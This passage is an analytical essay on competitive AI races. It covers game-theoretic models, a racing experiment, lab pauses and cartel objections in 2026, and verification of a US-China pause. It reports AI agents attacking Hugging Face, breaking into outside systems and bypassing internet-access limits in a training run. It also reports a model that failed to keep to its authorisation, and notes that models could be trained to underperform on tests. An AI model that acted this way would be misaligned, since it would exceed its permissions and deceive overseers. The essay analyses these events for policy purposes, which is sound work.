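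Suppose that development at full speed raises a firm's own profits by 20 per cent a year and lowers its rival's by 10 per cent, and that safety advances at half of full speed. If both firms slow down to match it, each gives up 5 per centage points of growth a year: 10 from its own slower progress, less the 5 it gains because its rival slows too. A firm that slows down alone gives up the full 10. If the risk of disaster above the safe level is constant, these two figures are the cutoffs in the model:

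- When the risk is below 5 per cent a year, the firms only race.
- When it is between 5 and 10 per cent, they may race or pace themselves.
- When it is above 10 per cent, pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not, because a firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.

Faster progress in safety lowers both cutoffs because the firms have less growth to give up. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 2 and 4 per cent. The danger matters here, unlike in Tan's model, because Fudenberg and Koh let both firms stay below the dangerous level.

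Patience also makes pacing more likely, but danger may make people less patient. Tan cites work by Growiec and Prettner in which people who face a higher risk of extinction care less about the future and so invest less in reducing that risk. If company leaders react the same way, greater danger would slow them less than Fudenberg and Koh's cutoffs suggest.

If safety research is already far behind, the leading firm keeps racing even when risk is high and it follows the pacing strategy, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long. This could matter a lot in practice, since developers and their critics disagree about how far behind safety research is now.

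Hidden capability makes pacing harder. In the middle range, each firm holds back because its rival would otherwise start to race. If a firm can develop a stronger model in secret and release it later, it builds up a lead before the rival can respond. The delay between development and release can last for months, as it did with GPT-4. Pacing in the middle range continues only if this delay is short enough, while above the upper cutoff it continues whatever the delay.

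Armstrong and his co-authors thought secrecy made a race safer, while Fudenberg and Koh find that it makes restraint harder to sustain. Much of the difference comes from timing. A team that chooses its precautions once can use information about a rival only to decide how much risk to take. Firms that keep adjusting their speed can also use it to check that a rival is still holding back. AI development looks more like the second case, at least until someone is close to winning permanently.

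Fudenberg and Koh study only two firms, so their results don't cover the effect of adding a third. A third firm would presumably make pacing harder, because each firm would have two rivals to watch and either could start a race.

### The racing experiment

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online to play a racing game for money, and analysed the choices of 338 of them, in 172 pairs. Each person played a company with one competitor. In every round, both players chose either Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. After the first five rounds, each further round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, and whoever was ahead at the end won a prize.

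A winner who had played Unsafe risked a setback that would wipe out all its earnings. The chance of this rose with the share of rounds in which it had played Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum was 90 per cent than when it was 60, but the two groups hardly differed (Cohen's *d*, the difference in standard deviations, was −0.03). They also expected a person's general willingness to gamble to predict unsafe choices, but it did not.

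The researchers added the 10 per cent group later, and it differed from the others by 0.34 and 0.32 standard deviations, a fairly small effect. Their regressions and discussion indicate that people played Unsafe more often when the risk was low, although one figure caption in the paper gives the opposite result.

The competitor's previous move was a better predictor of an Unsafe choice. In the simplest regression that included it, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the competitor had played Unsafe. In the analysis planned in advance, the odds ratio was only about 1.3 and just missed statistical significance.

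The evidence for the paper's title is weaker. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a third higher for each step they were behind. This association was barely significant in one version of the regression and not significant in another. Players who had just chosen Unsafe were, if anything, more likely to choose it again when they were ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns in exploratory analyses and caution against reading them as cause and effect.

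The experiment therefore gives moderate support to the idea that people take risks in response to their opponents' risk-taking, and only weak support to the idea that falling behind makes them reckless. Every race had two players, so the experiment doesn't show whether adding a third would have changed the results. The setback also hit only the player who had taken the risk, while an AI catastrophe would hit everyone.

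### How much depends on the number alone

In Cournot's market, the number of firms was enough to determine the mark-up, but the number of developers determines less in an AI race. The clearest difference is between one independent developer and more than one. Polborn's model implies that a lone developer would choose a safer level of restrictions. In Gan's model, a lone developer would face the same hurdle as labs under a common rule, because it would have nobody to beat and would bear all of the industry's losses. Both results are structural in Waltz's sense, because they don't depend on reckless leaders and require only that developers gain from being first and ignore the losses a catastrophe would cause their rivals.

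Beyond two developers, the direction of the effect depends on untested assumptions, such as whether each newcomer adds a new hazard and whether a shortcut still helps in a crowded field. Other features of the race can matter as much as the number of developers. In Gan's three-lab race, halving *κ* lowers the risk from 75 to 49 per cent, slightly more than removing a lab does. Three developers whose customers readily switch to a better, later model could therefore be safer than two in a market where the first to arrive usually keeps the lead.

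Fudenberg and Koh's middle range is the hardest result to explain by structure alone. In that range, two identical firms facing the same danger can either race or pace themselves, depending on what each expects the other to do. Knowing exactly how capability is distributed between them is therefore not enough to predict the outcome.

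## Restraint by developers and governments in 2026

In 2026 several frontier developers stopped part of their work and called for slower progress, so the year is a rough test of whether a small group of rivals can restrain itself.

There are reasons to expect that a small group of developers can restrain itself. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups are better than large ones at providing things that benefit all their members, because each member gets a larger share of the benefit. Suppose a developer gives up 20 by slowing down, and this spares the industry expected losses of 90, which its members would share equally. With three developers, the one that slows down saves itself 30, so it gains even if it acts alone. With nine, it saves itself only 10, so it does not slow down. The political scientist Kenneth Oye added in "Explaining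 Cooperation under Anarchy" (1985) that when there are few players, each can see who has broken a bargain and retaliate against that player alone. Small groups can also fix prices more easily, so a few developers well placed to slow down for safety could also do so for profit.

### Anthropic makes its promise conditional

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped that promise in the version that took effect on 24 February 2026. To explain the change, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a collective action problem in which, if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful developers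 would set the pace.

Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations involving models that could fit about two years of AI progress into one. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise applies when a careless rival is close behind, which is when a pause would put Anthropic at the greatest disadvantage.

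A structuralist would expect a company with close rivals to make this change, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports a matching explanation from one executive, who thought unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". But Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons other than competition in its announcement. It said that tests of its models' ability to help make biological weapons had given ambiguous results, that the US government had moved slowly on safety, and that no company could meet the highest security standards without outside help. The old pledge was also less firm than it sounded, because Anthropic could revise the policy whenever it liked. It had done so three times before February, and it published three more versions by 26 May.

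### The pauses and the call for a slower pace

In July more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fudenberg and Koh, the signatories asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow the most advanced AI.

OpenAI paused some of the training of its newest models for about two weeks in August, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reported in September that the company's largest planned training run was still on hold, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) dates the run's restart to 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside systems, paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

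On 12 September Dario Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier". The American Conservative's *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown* quotes him as wanting to slow down "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". He argued that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were increasingly building their successors. He also thought the swarm of agents that attacked Hugging Face could have done catastrophic damage if it had been more capable.

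Amodei proposed outside evaluators within each company, industry-wide coordination, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally. According to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*, evaluators would get desks, badges, company laptops and permissions close to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. Amodei wanted antitrust waivers for industry coordination, since competition law could prevent rivals from coordinating their pace. An earlier proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, identifies the same obstacle. In one of its four versions, a single auditor tests several developers' models, and all of them pause if any model fails. In another, the law requires developers to test their models and pause if they find dangerous capabilities.

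*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Sam Altman promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI and said the next day that the company didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with the direction but thought the details needed work, and pointed to his company's proposal for an industry standards body. Mark Zuckerberg, however, implied on 15 September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and mentioned that Meta had delayed its Muse model, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

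On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got around limits on its internet access. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, testing and running of its most capable models that involved tool use, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do in internal tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

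Anthropic and its rival Google kept introducing new models after Amodei's essay. Two days after the essay, Cheng (2026) noted in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* that other forces were still pushing for acceleration. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after the essay, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. By late November, Anthropic had also released Claude Fable 5.2.

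These releases are weaker evidence against restraint than they look. Developers often finish a model months before they release it, so we can infer little about the pace of research in September from a launch that month. In the pacing arrangement that Fudenberg and Koh analyse, only the leader holds back, while a firm that is behind keeps racing until it catches up. But Anthropic was not clearly behind. In early September, its Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were tied for first place on Artificial Analysis's index at 53 points, and Opus 5.5 then scored 58. Anthropic was behind only if OpenAI's unreleased models were better, which outsiders couldn't tell.

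### Why did they slow down?

Caution after accidents best explains the timing. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused after their own systems had misbehaved, and OpenAI tied its restarts to new safeguards rather than to anything its rivals did. Both companies deserve credit for this, but it doesn't show that either would stop before an accident. Meta's delay of Muse may be better evidence of that kind of restraint, although the only account of the reasons is Meta's own.

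A second explanation is that a few companies recognised a danger they all share. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the decision to pause depends on leaders' estimates of how bad a catastrophe would be. A frightening incident can raise those estimates without changing anyone's capability, so one company's accident could make all of them more careful. The quick replies to Amodei fit this explanation. So does the change in what he and Hassabis thought possible, since Semafor reported in February that both had suggested no company could slow down alone without regulators' involvement. But developers can agree that everyone should slow down without doing so themselves. If shared danger were enough, we would expect them to match one another's pauses, and the clearest matching so far concerns evaluators, who check how a company works but don't limit its speed.

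Public pressure probably encouraged restraint. Roussel and colleagues cite polls in which 64 per cent of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Pressure from Washington is a poor explanation, because in February Anthropic complained that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and in September the president was still arguing against a slowdown.

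### The charge that pacing is a cartel

Critics of the September statements suspected a commercial motive. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to a few dominant companies bending competition rules and setting terms for everyone else, which he called "a cartel by any other name". Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had said the week before that AI labs stressed security problems because they planned to sell security products. Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported independent auditors but insisted that a few organisations must not control the technology. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face said that a few labs could not solve AI safety in private, and his company asked to join Anthropic's evaluator programme.

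If AI developers slowed their research together, it would be more like an agreement not to compete on new products than an ordinary cartel. Such an agreement saves research costs and keeps existing models profitable for longer, and customers would lose from it even if prices stayed the same. An ordinary cartel raises prices by selling less. In Cournot's model, five firms that began to act as one would triple their mark-up. Slower research would not directly raise prices this way, because it frees computing power that developers can sell to customers.

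The objection is therefore plausible, and it is strongest against rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Anthropic does note in its policy that regulators should spare smaller developers unnecessary burdens. Altman's view that OpenAI needs no antitrust exemption also counts against the cartel charge, since a cartel would want one. So does the cost of shelving a finished model while competitors launch theirs. Altman also ruled out selling OpenAI's shares to the public in 2026, calling it "ill-advised" given concerns about AI safety. Anthropic listed its shares two months after Amodei's essay, which gave it many new owners with an interest in fast growth.

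Even if the companies are partly protecting themselves, a slower pace could still be right. A price cartel gains at its customers' expense, but the public would also benefit if a slowdown reduced the risk of catastrophe. Their motive matters more in deciding who should set the pace, because companies that profit from a pause would be poor judges of when to end it.

### Washington rejects brakes

President Trump said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Earlier that month he had said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, which would make safety depend on one person's judgement.

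The investor David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, asked why companies wanted government intervention when nothing prevented them from slowing down on their own. If they didn't want superintelligence, he said, they could agree not to build it, and demanding their preferred regulations first would look like blackmail. Olson's theory explains part of the reason, since a company may want everyone to slow down but still lose by slowing down first. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, which warned that stopping alone would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China".

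*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines that last fear with a model of two countries, one six months behind the other. The follower makes 81 per cent of its initial progress by learning from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to learn, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. With the same illustrative inputs as Gan's model of competing labs, a race between the countries has an 80 per cent chance of ending in a global catastrophe. A one-year pause cuts this to 29 per cent if only the leader pauses and to 27 per cent if both do.

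The administration could still find support in the model, because some restraints increase the risk of catastrophe. A monthly ceiling on the leader's own risk raises the global chance of catastrophe from 80 to 97 per cent, because it slows the leader mainly near the end, when AI is most dangerous, and so lets a reckless follower catch up. But limiting the leader's research to 5 per cent of its computing power from the start, with 25 per cent for safety, lowers the global chance to 41 per cent.

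All these figures assume that the danger ends for both countries as soon as one finishes safely. If the follower's project remains dangerous until it finishes too, a two-year pause by both countries leaves a 79 per cent chance of catastrophe instead of 7 per cent.

The US government's September agreements did not limit the speed of AI development. After Trump met the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Such a channel could help if one country's AI agents broke into the other's systems and it was unclear whether the attack was deliberate. On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord. Gan describes it as a commitment to four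 layers of safety controls and audits, without penalties. A company that broke it would risk its reputation and perhaps the government's goodwill.

### What a pause between states would need

Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, would limit the speed of AI development. The United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause development in 2035, when AI matches the best human experts, and resume it in 2040. Each would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and developers would train models only in audited facilities.

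Inspectors would have to find cheating early enough for the other country to respond, and Gan shows why this gets harder over time. Even if both countries keep the agreement, they go on installing chips, so a secret project that starts later has more computing power and reaches the leader's frozen level sooner. A project started at the beginning of the pause would take 12 months, one started after a year would take 8.6 months, and one started after two years would take 5.7 months, although the visible gap between the countries would not have changed.

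In Gan's example, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, a race is worth 1, and cheating without being caught in time is worth 3.2. If inspectors have a probability *p* of catching a cheat in time, restraint pays when

2.5 ≥ *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 3.2,

which means that *p* must be at least 32 per cent. Deterrence therefore doesn't require anything like certain detection. It does leave a country that cheats anyway with a 68 per cent chance of success.

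Inspections also cost money, and neither country will pay more for them than it gains by avoiding a race. At Gan's prices, the best monitoring they would pay for takes an average of 18 months to uncover a secret project. That gives a 32 per cent chance of detection only if the cheating country needs at least 6.9 months to catch up. The catch-up time falls below 6.9 months in month 18.9, and after that at least one country would do better to refuse the inspections or cheat.

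| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart its own project | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Both countries do equal safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |
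| The countries are equal in everything, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

The last two rows concern how the distribution of AI affects order. In this model, equality between two powers makes an agreement harder to keep, whereas Mearsheimer thought it kept the peace. A follower with as much computing power as the leader relies less on copying and could catch up in 4.4 months, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The current American advantage in chips would therefore make a pause easier to enforce, and a pause would last longer if it also limited new chips.

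Gan chose the example's values for illustration, so the months are not forecasts. Gan also assumes that overtaking a paused rival is valuable in itself. With the values Gan chose, a follower that cheated from the first day would pass the leader, but the leader would still be first to surpass human scientists after restarting. Deterrence can also weaken if a race is likely enough to kill everyone, because the leader may prefer to stay paused even after it catches the follower cheating, and the follower may know this. With the 80 per cent risk above, an agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4, once safety research has made a race more survivable.

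Cheaper inspections would help most, and AI chips could do part of the work. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that records what the chip does. The processor could certify that a model used less than an agreed amount of computing power without revealing the exact amount or how the model works. If someone opened the case, the processor would erase the secret key it needs to sign these certificates, and it could also destroy the chip.

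This would ease a problem that Gan's costs leave out. Gan cites Jane Vaynman and Andrew Coe's argument that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can expose a country to attack. But Petrie and colleagues accept that the cases would have to withstand tampering by governments, and that early versions might be less secure. Certificates about a model's abilities would be harder to trust than those about computing power, since a developer could train a model to do badly on the tests. The processors could also verify only the chips that contain them, so inspectors would still have to look for the chips that China and the United States already own, including those smuggled into China.
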